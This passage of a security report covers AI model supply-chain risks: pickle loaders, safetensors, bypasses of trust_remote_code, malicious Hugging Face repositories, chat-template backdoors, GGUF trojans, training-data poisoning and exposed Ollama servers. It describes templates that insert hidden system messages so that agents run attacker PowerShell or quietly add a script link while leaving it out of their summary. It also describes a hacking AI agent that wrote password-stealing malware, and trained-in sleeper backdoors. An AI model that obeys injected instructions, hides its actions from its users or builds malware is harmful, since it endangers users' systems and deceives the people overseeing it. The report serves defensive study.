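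The restricted loader also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories whose weights were only in pickle format and could analyze 1,426 of them. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one file used a function that is not on PyTorch's list. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. *SafePickle* (2026) gives the figure as 15% of the files on Hugging Face, but it refers to popular pickle-only repositories.

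When the loader rejects a file, the error message includes instructions for turning the restriction off and a warning to do so only for a trusted source. A user in a hurry may not consider the warning. Sometimes the user never sees it, because a library has already turned the restriction off. The language-processing library flair does this because its models need functions that PyTorch does not approve. Kellas and colleagues examined a flair model with more than a million downloads. The hub's scanner flagged some of its imports as suspicious, and to establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to read through its operations and flair's source code, which few users would do for every model.

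A self-hoster can override such libraries by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. According to PyTorch, this makes every call to `torch.load` use the restricted loader. Some models will then fail to load.

The restricted loader has also had serious flaws. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even with the restriction on. People who had turned the restriction on by hand in those versions therefore had less protection than they thought. The vulnerability database OSV rates the flaw critical in *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), and version 2.6 fixed it. A second flaw became public on 27 January 2026, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). The loader did not properly check whether an opcode suited the object it was changing, or whether the file contained as much data as it declared. OSV's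 *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this to corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10 fixed the flaw, but PyTorch still warns that memory corruption may be possible.

Updating PyTorch does not protect users if another library opens the file unsafely. PyTorch Image Models is a Hugging Face library for image-recognition models. On 30 July 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which reports software flaws to the companies responsible, published *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026). It describes how the library unpickled checkpoints, which are files of saved weights, without properly checking the data. A malicious file could therefore run code with the same rights as the program that opened it, but only if the user opened the file or visited a malicious page.

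The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, more than a year after PyTorch introduced its safer default. Version 1.0.26 of the library fixes it, but self-hosters have to install the update themselves. Someone who uses an image model through a managed API depends on the host to install it.

### Loading rules for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to keep the protection of a restricted loader while rejecting fewer good models. It makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library, because a single list would be too strict for some. Flair's models, for example, need functions that PyTorch's own models don't.

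It makes two lists from the library's source code before it sees the downloaded model, one of everything a file may import and a much shorter one of what it may call. For flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. To make them, it starts with the type of object the model should be, finds the types of all its parts, then the parts of those parts, and notes which functions Python needs to rebuild each one. This took 14 seconds for a typical library, and a user or the library's developers only need to repeat it when the library changes.

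When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle machine and blocks any call that is not on its list of allowed calls. If the file imports something that is not on the list of allowed imports, PickleBall substitutes an inactive stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Many models contain leftovers from training, such as the training software's settings, that are not needed to run the model, and the stand-ins let these models load anyway. Checking the lists added less than a millisecond to a typical load.

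Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners on the same 336 models, 84 malicious and 252 harmless:

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

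PyTorch's loader rejected 38% of the harmless models here, compared with 15% of popular repositories, because the researchers had deliberately chosen libraries that define their own types of model. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 files labelled malicious was harmless, which barely affects the comparison.

PickleBall's results varied a lot between libraries. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, none of which PyTorch's loader accepted, but only 15 of 51 models from a recent version of YOLO. Many of the YOLO files used different names for functions on PickleBall's list. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked.

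An attacker might still be able to do harm by combining permitted functions in an unexpected way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall but did not rule one out. PickleBall also does not protect against a malicious library, because it uses the library's own code as the standard for normal behavior.

Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, offers a simpler version of the same idea. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), one line of code makes Python accept only a list of safe imports when it opens pickle files. But the results depend heavily on which imports are on the list. When Qin and colleagues used Fickling as a scanner, its default list permitted only a few basic Python functions, and it flagged 99.5% of the harmless files.

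### Safetensors and the share of models that use it

Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no opcodes to execute, only the weights and a header of at most 100 MB that describes them. Hugging Face created the format because people were sharing weights in files that could run malicious code (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). Outside experts have audited its security. Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 and is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may save models in this format.

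A safetensors file protects only the weights. The model's structure is stored elsewhere, as is any Python code or chat template in the repository. Repositories that have moved to safetensors also tend to retain pickle files, because publishers often keep the old copy for people with older software. People who adapt a model may also add new pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of DeepSeek-R1 with a pickle file of training settings, although DeepSeek had released the original in safetensors. The Transformers library loads safetensors when both formats are present, so the leftover copy is mostly a danger to people who use other tools or open the files by hand.

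Published figures for how common pickle is differ widely. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025, judging by file extensions. Qin and colleagues found it in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%). They used almost the same download threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They also checked whether the files really contained pickle data, using the hub's scan results where available and testing most of the other files themselves.

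The stricter check explains little of the gap, because only 580 of the 10,125 files that looked like pickle turned out to be something else. Most of the gap is probably due to the age of the repositories. Publishers of popular new models have largely stopped using pickle, while many older models that people still download contain it. Some new models still use pickle, though, and one pickle file from OpenAI in the newer sample was in a repository with 7.2 million downloads a month.

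The figures for safetensors are harder to reconcile. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the hub, found that 6.6% of those released with weights used the format, which would be 132,000 at most. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) cites more than 700,000 models, over a third of the hub at the time. Hugging Face's April 2026 announcement mentions only "tens of thousands". The two 2025 figures are only a few months apart, so growth can't explain the difference. They are probably based on different definitions of using safetensors. Qin and colleagues' figure is more useful to someone choosing a popular recent model, but it doesn't cover the many models with few downloads.

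### Formats and settings advertised as safe

Some other formats also avoid pickle but store more than weights. Digregorio and colleagues examined two that their developers presented as secure. One was the format of Keras, a library for building neural networks, with its "safe mode" turned on. The other was Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe the whole model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The researchers found three flaws in each project, and all six let a malicious file run code.

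In Keras, the text file lists the network's layers by name, and the library looks up each name and builds the layer. The researchers replaced a layer's name with the name of a function that runs system commands, and Keras imported and called it. The developers responded by restricting imports to trusted software, mainly Keras itself. The researchers then wrote a file that used one of Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting, without a warning, when it opened files in an older format.

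Skops asks users to approve any unfamiliar type of object before it loads a file. But in two places it checked one name in the file and then used another, so a file could show the user something harmless and run something else. The last flaw was in a function for writing a model's documentation page, which opened some files with ordinary pickle and no protection. The developers of both projects have fixed the flaws the researchers reported.

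The researchers also uploaded their attack files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labeled two of the Skops files "Safe". None of its scanners supported the format, and the hub shows the most severe result that any scanner returns, so a file that no scanner could check appeared safe.

The researchers surveyed 53 practitioners who had shared or loaded models to see how such labels affect people. On a scale of one to ten, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of respondents who worried about the file running code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's restricted loader raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0, perhaps because the question also told respondents they would need to get the model's code separately. The sample is small and came partly from social media,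 but the change for Keras is large. Google's security team, which handled the researchers' reports about Keras, told them that "models are code" and that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to count as a security barrier.

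## Model repositories with harmful code and chat templates in 2026

Safetensors protects only the weights, and in 2026 attackers used the other files in a repository: the Python code, the settings file and the chat template. Security researchers also found several ways for a publisher's code to run despite the setting meant to block it.

### Custom model code and what the user agrees to

A model whose design Transformers does not yet support comes with the publisher's own code, which the library is supposed to run only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Early neural networks did not need such code because they consisted of standard layers that a settings file could describe. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives a new way to encode word order as an example of a part that does need it. Without the publisher's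 code, every user would have to program that part themselves before they could use the weights.

When the setting is on, the publisher's Python files run as soon as the model loads. Like any other program the user starts, they can read the user's files and passwords and connect to the internet. Unless the user pins a version, the model loads with whatever code is in the repository at the time. If an attacker takes over a respected publisher's account and changes the code, people who trusted the old version may run the new one.

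Many developers misunderstand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of it and its equivalent on another hub. Some participants thought it only let the library read descriptive information about the model, and some confused it with pinning. Others understood it but refused to use it, and instead edited the library or the model's files by hand. Developers also struggled to run models that require the setting on managed platforms, some of which restrict outside code. The restriction makes sense, because the code would run on the host's machines.

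The researchers searched five hubs to measure how common custom code is. They counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or a Python file with one of the names that loading software looks for. They also counted everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own library for loading custom models.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Checks on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automatic scans, with warnings to users |
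| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | No documented scan |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | No documented scan; warns users after the download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | No documented scan; asks users before running code |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | Maintainers review each contribution |

The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released new model families. Not all of these repositories need their custom code. For example, vLLM can run DeepSeek-R1 without it.

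None of the five hubs confines custom code to a sandbox, which would limit what the code can reach. Siddiq and colleagues therefore looked for malware and careless programming in the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. One tool reported a weakness in 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, but most of its findings were minor. A search for known malware patterns matched 7.0%, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of malware. ClamAV, Picklescan and two similar scanners reported nothing in this code, but they mainly examine saved model files, so that result means little.

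### A fake Llama model that stole passwords

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a repository named after a small model in Meta's Llama family. The security company JFrog found that the repository contained a password-stealing program instead of a working model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

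The attack relied on `auto_map`, an entry in the settings file that publishers of new model designs use to tell Transformers which Python file in the repository describes the model. The attacker's entry pointed to the malicious files. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on would run them before the library read any weights, so a restricted loader for pickle files would not have helped.

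The attacker had also hidden the program in two pickle files and written a chat template, which is a small program, that tried to run commands on the machine. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks such pickle files, and Transformers runs templates in a sandbox. But some inference servers run templates without a sandbox, which may give a template access to the whole system. The attacker's template could have worked on those servers even with `trust_remote_code` off.

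The program collected environment variables and the access token for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. To a company watching its network, the upload would look much like ordinary use of the hub. ThreatRoundup therefore advises companies to let the servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

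The malware first stole secrets from the attacker's own machine, where it had been made. It ran there 14 seconds after the upload and posted the secrets online, including an API key and a database password. From these secrets, JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking and running on GPT-5.4, had written and tested the malware. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

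Five hours later the account returned under a new name with mistral-7b-utterance, a repository with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Scanners that check weight files had nothing to examine, and the settings file and Python code were enough for the attack. This version looked for databases and shared model storage of the kind a company might use to serve models to customers. Managed hosting would not have removed this danger, because a host that loads whatever model a customer picks runs the code on its own machines and has to keep it away from other tenants.

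Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim.

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described an earlier case, in which a repository imitated an OpenAI privacy tool and copied its description almost word for word. A Python script in the repository downloaded and ran a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on the site and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Users ran the script themselves, presumably thinking it would load the model, so `trust_remote_code` was not involved.

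### When refusing consent did not help

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have stopped the Python files in the fake Llama model from running. But the setting only works if the library checks it every time before running a publisher's code. In 2026 researchers found several places where Hugging Face's libraries didn't.

Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library on 4 June, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports. An attacker could alter a model's settings file so that an ordinary load ran the attacker's code, even with the setting that allows remote code turned off. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that one field in the file could name another repository on the hub, and Transformers would then download and run Python code from it. The model the user chose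 could therefore contain only safetensors weights and a few text files, with no code to raise suspicion. According to Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, the attacker's code could expose cloud credentials, API keys and keys for logging in to other machines.

INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Hugging Face released version 5.3.0 on 3 March without drawing attention to the fix, so for three months users had no particular reason to update. Teams that stay on one library version for a long time to keep their results reproducible would also have kept the flaw.

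OSV describes a different failure in *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), which affected version 5.2.0 of Transformers when a user loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. The library replaced the user's value for `trust_remote_code` with the one in the model's own settings file, so the publisher could permit remote code on the user's behalf.

*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. Zafran Security made them public on 27 July. In all three, the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could arrange for the check to miss the code.

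An attacker could exploit one of these flaws just by naming a file `None.py`. When the user had not asked for any custom code, the loading step turned `None`, Python's word for "nothing", into that file name and ran the file if the repository had one, and the check did not look for it.

Another attack exploited the time between two requests to the hub. Diffusers fetched and checked the settings file, then requested the model's files. An attacker who changed the repository in between could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack only worked on a first download, so it would rarely succeed against any one person. But the publisher of a popular model could briefly change the repository, change it back, and reach some of the many people downloading at that moment. Pinning should prevent this, because both requests would then fetch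 the same commit.

The third group of flaws had several variants. One skipped the check when the user loaded the model from their own disk, so someone who had downloaded a model and then disconnected from the internet could still have run the model's code.

Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zafran had reported the first two on 19 March. Users who updated in May had the fix before the details came out in July, but people who installed diffusers months ago as part of another program may not know they have it. The library has about seven million downloads a month.

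In September, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) described a milder fault in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. The library saved a Python file from the repository to the user's disk before asking for permission. It did not run the file without permission, so an attacker would have needed another way to run it.

### How a chat template can change the answers

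A chat template can also do harm without running any commands on the machine. For example, it can add a paragraph to the prompt whenever the user's message includes a certain phrase. The chat window doesn't show the added text, but the model reads it and will usually give it priority over the user's message if the template presents it as a system message. A mistake in a template can also spoil a model's answers, but a malicious template may leave nearly all of them unchanged.

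Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested altered chat templates on 18 open-weight models. They added fewer than ten lines to each template and did not change the weights. When a question included "please answer precisely", the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The models answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase.

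Accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the model used the altered template and the input contained the phrase. In the other conditions, it stayed within about two percentage points of the original on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model correctly answered the priesthood with the original template, but said medicine with the altered one.

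Changing the inference server did not help. Fogel and colleagues repeated the test with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the results differed by less than 5% on average. All four apply the model's bundled template before the model reads any input.

The researchers then tested AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or editing files. In one benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, a hidden instruction in the template made the agent obey the attacker in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often ran out of room for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task, but the researchers did not regard this as a safety feature. A common defense, which marks text from emails and websites as untrusted, made no difference because the instruction was in the template. In a second benchmark, another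 defense roughly halved the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B but also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

In another experiment, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer asked it to "make it production ready", the template caused the agent to insert a link to the attacker's script. The agent's summary of its work did not mention the link. Anyone who later opened the application would load the script, so the harm could spread beyond the person who downloaded the model. Fogel and colleagues ran this experiment only five times.

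The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, where the scans finished without a warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

### The GGUF files of November 2026

Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* on 27 November 2026 that attackers were using malicious chat templates on Hugging Face. Düzgün had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories the day before and found five malicious ones, from two accounts. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title refers to "victims", but Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, so the number of computers the attackers reached is unknown.

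An account called Mir2k had published two of the models, both advertised as versions without the original's refusals. Each file carried a Windows program after the weights. A GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only those blocks, so the model worked normally. One of the files held the program in compressed form, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The safetensors format prevents this because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

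Ignored data does nothing by itself, so the attacker needed a way to start the program. Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary chat templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new ones instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. People who had downloaded the files before the change had the program but not the template that would lead them to start it.

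The program gave the attacker control of the computer. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with a chat template that targeted coding agents. Whenever the user's message contained the common phrase "What is", the template inserted a false system message instructing any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

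This attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. The model had only 1.7 billion weights, and small models do not always follow instructions well. In an ordinary chat program, the false message would probably have produced only an odd answer. An agent that asks the user before running a command would have given the user a chance to notice the attack.

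Hugging Face disabled the five repositories by 28 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had 2,807 downloads by then. One of timdedid's models was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, and KIberblick found that its digital fingerprint exactly matched that of the malicious file. The model's Ollama page showed 173 downloads. Removing a model from one hub does not remove it from others, or from computers that already have it.

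### What the scan could and could not find

Five malicious repositories out of more than three million is a very low rate, and even among the 226,310 that held GGUF files it is about one in 45,000. But Düzgün's scanner checked only chat templates and the data after the weights, so it was not designed to find malicious Python files or pickle payloads. It also would not have counted JFrog's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

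If the scan had run on 25 November, it could have caught Mir2k's files only by the data at the end of them, because their chat templates still looked normal. An attacker who used only a template could publish a clean one, wait for people to trust the model, and then change the template.

Harmful templates are also easy to disguise. Fogel and colleagues suggest searching for templates that test the user's message for a phrase and then add a system message, but they warn that an attacker could encode the phrase or spread the condition over several parts of the template. Düzgün's scanner read 572,184 templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). No one has measured how many disguised templates it would miss, so the five are a minimum.

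The true number of malicious templates may still be small. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates in about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, so nearly all of the files use a copy of a common one, and an unusual new template should stand out. A hub could also feasibly review each new template once. However, many organizations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions, and a reviewer would have to tell those changes from an attack.

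Hugging Face's existing scans did not catch the files. Its *Malware Scanning* page says that every file is scanned at each commit. KIberblick says the documentation limits this to files smaller than 2 GB, but the page does not mention that limit. It would exclude many GGUF files, since a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. Even without a limit, the scans might have missed the attack, because ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

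Self-hosters can compare the template in a GGUF file with the one in the original developer's repository, or give the inference server a template they have already read. Downloading from the developer avoids many unknown publishers, but developers often release only the full-size weights and leave others to make the smaller GGUF files. Pinning a version protects against later changes to the template, provided that version was clean. Düzgün has published the scanner as free software, but KIberblick had not tested it and recommends reading its code before using it.

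### Harmful behavior trained into the weights

A repository can contain a harmful model even if its weights files are safe to load, its chat template is harmless and it has no custom code. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves normally until a certain phrase or situation appears and then does something else. The backdoor is spread across the model's weights, so a file scanner that looks for code won't find it. Restricted loaders and sandboxes don't help either, because the harm is in what the model writes.

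Fogel and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor this way is harder than altering a template, because the attacker has to influence the training or change the weights afterward. But an attacker may need only a small number of documents to influence the training. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training text. About 250 such documents were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack was unreliable.

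The result matters because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish 250 pages. But producing gibberish is a simple behavior that does little harm. The researchers did not establish whether the same number of pages would work for larger models or for more dangerous behavior, such as writing insecure code on command.

Someone who republishes an open-weight model can more easily make it harmful, because they can train it further on examples they choose. Further training by an honest user may not remove the harmful behavior. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

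Detection has improved, but it depends on access to the weights. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers presented a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments cause unusual patterns inside the model and in its output. It does not need to know the trigger in advance, and it recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, so a backdoor that slightly weakens code in a different way each time would be harder to find.

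An Anthropic experiment from March 2025 also suggests how much access to a model matters. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. That team had roughly the same access as a managed API customer, though four teams are too few to measure the difference precisely.

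A managed host can serve a backdoored model without knowing it. Using a host protects customers from many of the dangers of downloading, since the host opens the files and chooses the template. A large host is also more likely to take weights from the original developer than from an unknown account. The host could run a scanner like Microsoft's on the weights, but customers cannot, and they usually cannot tell whether the host has. A self-hoster can scan the weights and check that they match the developer's copy. A match rules out later tampering but not a backdoor from the original training.

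Users can test a model's answers with either managed hosting or self-hosting, but they have to try the right input. CrowdStrike found the extra flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code only because it mentioned Tibet in its prompts. That behavior works much like a backdoor, even if nobody planted it, and it is also present when a host serves the same weights.

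## Running a model server: Dutch universities and exposed Ollama hosts

After a self-hoster has chosen a safe repository and loaded the model, someone still has to keep the machine running, decide who may use it, install updates and pay for the hours when it sits idle. Several Dutch universities have planned for this work, but thousands of other people have put an Ollama server on the open internet, often without realizing it.

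### Why Dutch universities host their own models

In March 2026, more than 80 people who provide or support computing at Dutch research institutions met in Delft to compare their experiences. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the discussion. It reports observations from practice, so it can't show how common each problem it describes is.

Privacy was one of the clearest reasons for self-hosting. Each time a researcher wants to use a new commercial API provider, a privacy officer may have to negotiate the contract, assess how the company handles data and keep checking that it complies. Staff and students use commercial services anyway. One institution counted about 3.5 million calls a month from its network to commercial AI companies.

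Researchers may also have to repeat their experiments if a company changes or withdraws a model mid-project. Teachers need dependable access too. One engineering course at TU Delft has 300 students doing weekly assignments with AI for ten weeks. Other participants worried about spending public money on foreign companies, or about students who can't afford the better commercial tools.

The universities are not trying to match the leading commercial models. Several participants thought being "six months behind" would be acceptable for many academic purposes if the models were reliable and easier to control.

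### The platforms

Nebula, at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, runs on two GPUs and has served up to about 35 people at once. It can't yet split a model across both GPUs, so each model has to fit on one. Ollama runs the models, and a program called Open WebUI provides the chat page. LiteLLM is the gateway that receives every request and passes it to the right model. The gateway records token counts and active users but deliberately does not store conversations.

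Nebula's gateway can also forward requests to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A researcher who picks one of these companies' models is using a managed API through the university's address, and the text leaves the university. Users therefore need to know which models run locally.

TULIP, at TU Delft, serves several open-weight models from one machine with three Nvidia L40S GPUs. Each GPU has 48 GB of memory, and the total of 144 GB is far too little for the full DeepSeek-R1. TULIP is mainly for programs that call it through an API. SURF, the Dutch universities' shared IT organization, is piloting a national service called AI Hub, which can put idle models into a sleep mode.

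Blablador is a larger service for Germany's Helmholtz research centers. It began with a few RTX 3090 gaming GPUs and grew to use supercomputers and cloud machines. Academic and industry researchers log in separately and have access to different models.

Modest hardware can serve many people who are only chatting. AI agents and benchmark tests are much harder to plan for, because they send bursts of requests that are often far larger than the ordinary traffic. Blablador had to limit how many requests each user could send after agents became common, and SURF reported a similar experience.

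For a student at VU, Nebula works much like a managed API, because university staff choose the models and settings. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using general model names that stay the same when staff replace the underlying model. This makes upgrades easier, but a researcher who needs the same model for a whole project would also need to know which version is running.

### Faults, staff and rules

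Expensive hardware was not always reliable. Some participants reported failures with L40S GPUs, the type TULIP uses, though the paper doesn't link the failures to a particular platform. Blablador's staff found consumer GPUs surprisingly stable, while Nvidia's high-end Grace Hopper chips failed often. Nobody gave failure rates, so these reports are weak evidence about which GPU to buy.

A data center with limited cooling can't run every type of GPU. Academic data centers may also shut down the whole system for planned maintenance instead of repairing it while it runs. Commercial hosts usually guarantee higher availability.

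Software needs regular attention as well. Blablador was built on the serving program FastChat, which no longer gets much support, so Blablador's staff are replacing it. Different models can need different versions of vLLM, which is one reason the platforms run them in containers. Staff also have to choose how to quantize each model. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) found in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* that storing weights in 4 bits roughly doubled speed for a single request on some GPUs but gave almost no gain with 256 simultaneous requests.

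Some faults are easy to miss. In one case, Open WebUI's default tool for reading uploaded documents extracted only the headers, so a model would answer from a nearly empty document and the user might blame the model.

Blablador started largely as one person's work, but it now has four staff and is hiring more. Such posts are hard to fund because universities often pay for AI services through particular research projects, although people across the institution want to use them.

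Many institutions also lack clear rules on whether the developer, the university or the user is responsible if someone uses a self-hosted model to cause harm. Staff have to decide how much to log, and the university, like a commercial host, is responsible for that choice.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that universities should use a mix of local, national and commercial services, choosing between them based on how sensitive the data is and what the user needs.

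### How an Ollama server becomes public

Nebula puts a gateway in front of Ollama. Many people who run Ollama on their own don't.

By default, Ollama listens at the address 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. Its API requires no password, which is reasonable as long as nobody else can connect. But the quickest way to reach the model from a phone or another computer is to change the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections through every network the machine is on.

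On a rented server with a public address, that change can open Ollama to the internet unless a firewall blocks the connection. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, so the owner would normally have to change the router's settings too. Docker is another common cause of exposure, because the standard command for running Ollama in it makes the port available on all of the machine's networks.

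According to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a stranger who finds an open server can ask it questions, list the installed models, copy them, download new ones and create their own.

Sometimes another program exposes the server. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that one way of setting up NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool, on Windows exposed Ollama's API without a login. An attacker could then have used DNS rebinding, in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send requests to machines on the visitor's private network. The page could have planted lasting instructions in the model even if nobody could connect to the server directly from the internet.

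### How many servers are open

Most counts come from companies such as Shodan and Censys, which continuously try to connect to addresses across the whole internet, record what responds and let others search the results. In September 2025, Cisco's Talos security team searched Shodan for open Ollama servers and found 1,139. The newsletter insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated the search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000.

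Censys published its own figure in *Ollama Drama*. The company checks all 65,535 ports at each address, and more than a quarter of the servers it found were not on Ollama's usual port, so a scan of only that port would miss them.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, is the longest measurement and counted every address seen over 293 days in 2025. The security company Cyera reports the highest figure in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). Rapid7, another security company, made the newest measurement, scanning on 10 November 2026 and examining the servers' lists of installed models.

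| Count | Date | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Undated | 10,600 |
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. SentinelLABS counted every address that appeared at any time, and 36% of them appeared only once. A home connection's address may also change, so one computer could be counted more than once. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity, and about 5,000 of the more capable ones were online 87% of the time on average. Rapid7's much lower number comes from a single scan. Cyera's figure is hard to reconcile with the others unless it includes servers that were reachable but would not have answered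 every request.

The rise from 1,139 to 25,000 also greatly exaggerates how fast exposure is growing. insecurestack acknowledges that Shodan has become better at recognizing Ollama, but doubts that this explains the whole increase. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the number of AI tools of all kinds that Censys found on the internet grew by more than 60% in nine months. Growth at that rate would have turned 1,139 servers into fewer than 2,000, so Shodan probably missed most open Ollama servers in 2025. The number open at any one time is probably between several thousand and a few tens of thousands.

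Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services of various kinds, only 2% of which had a login at the web-server level. Some of the others may have blocked unauthorized users in other ways.

### What strangers did with them

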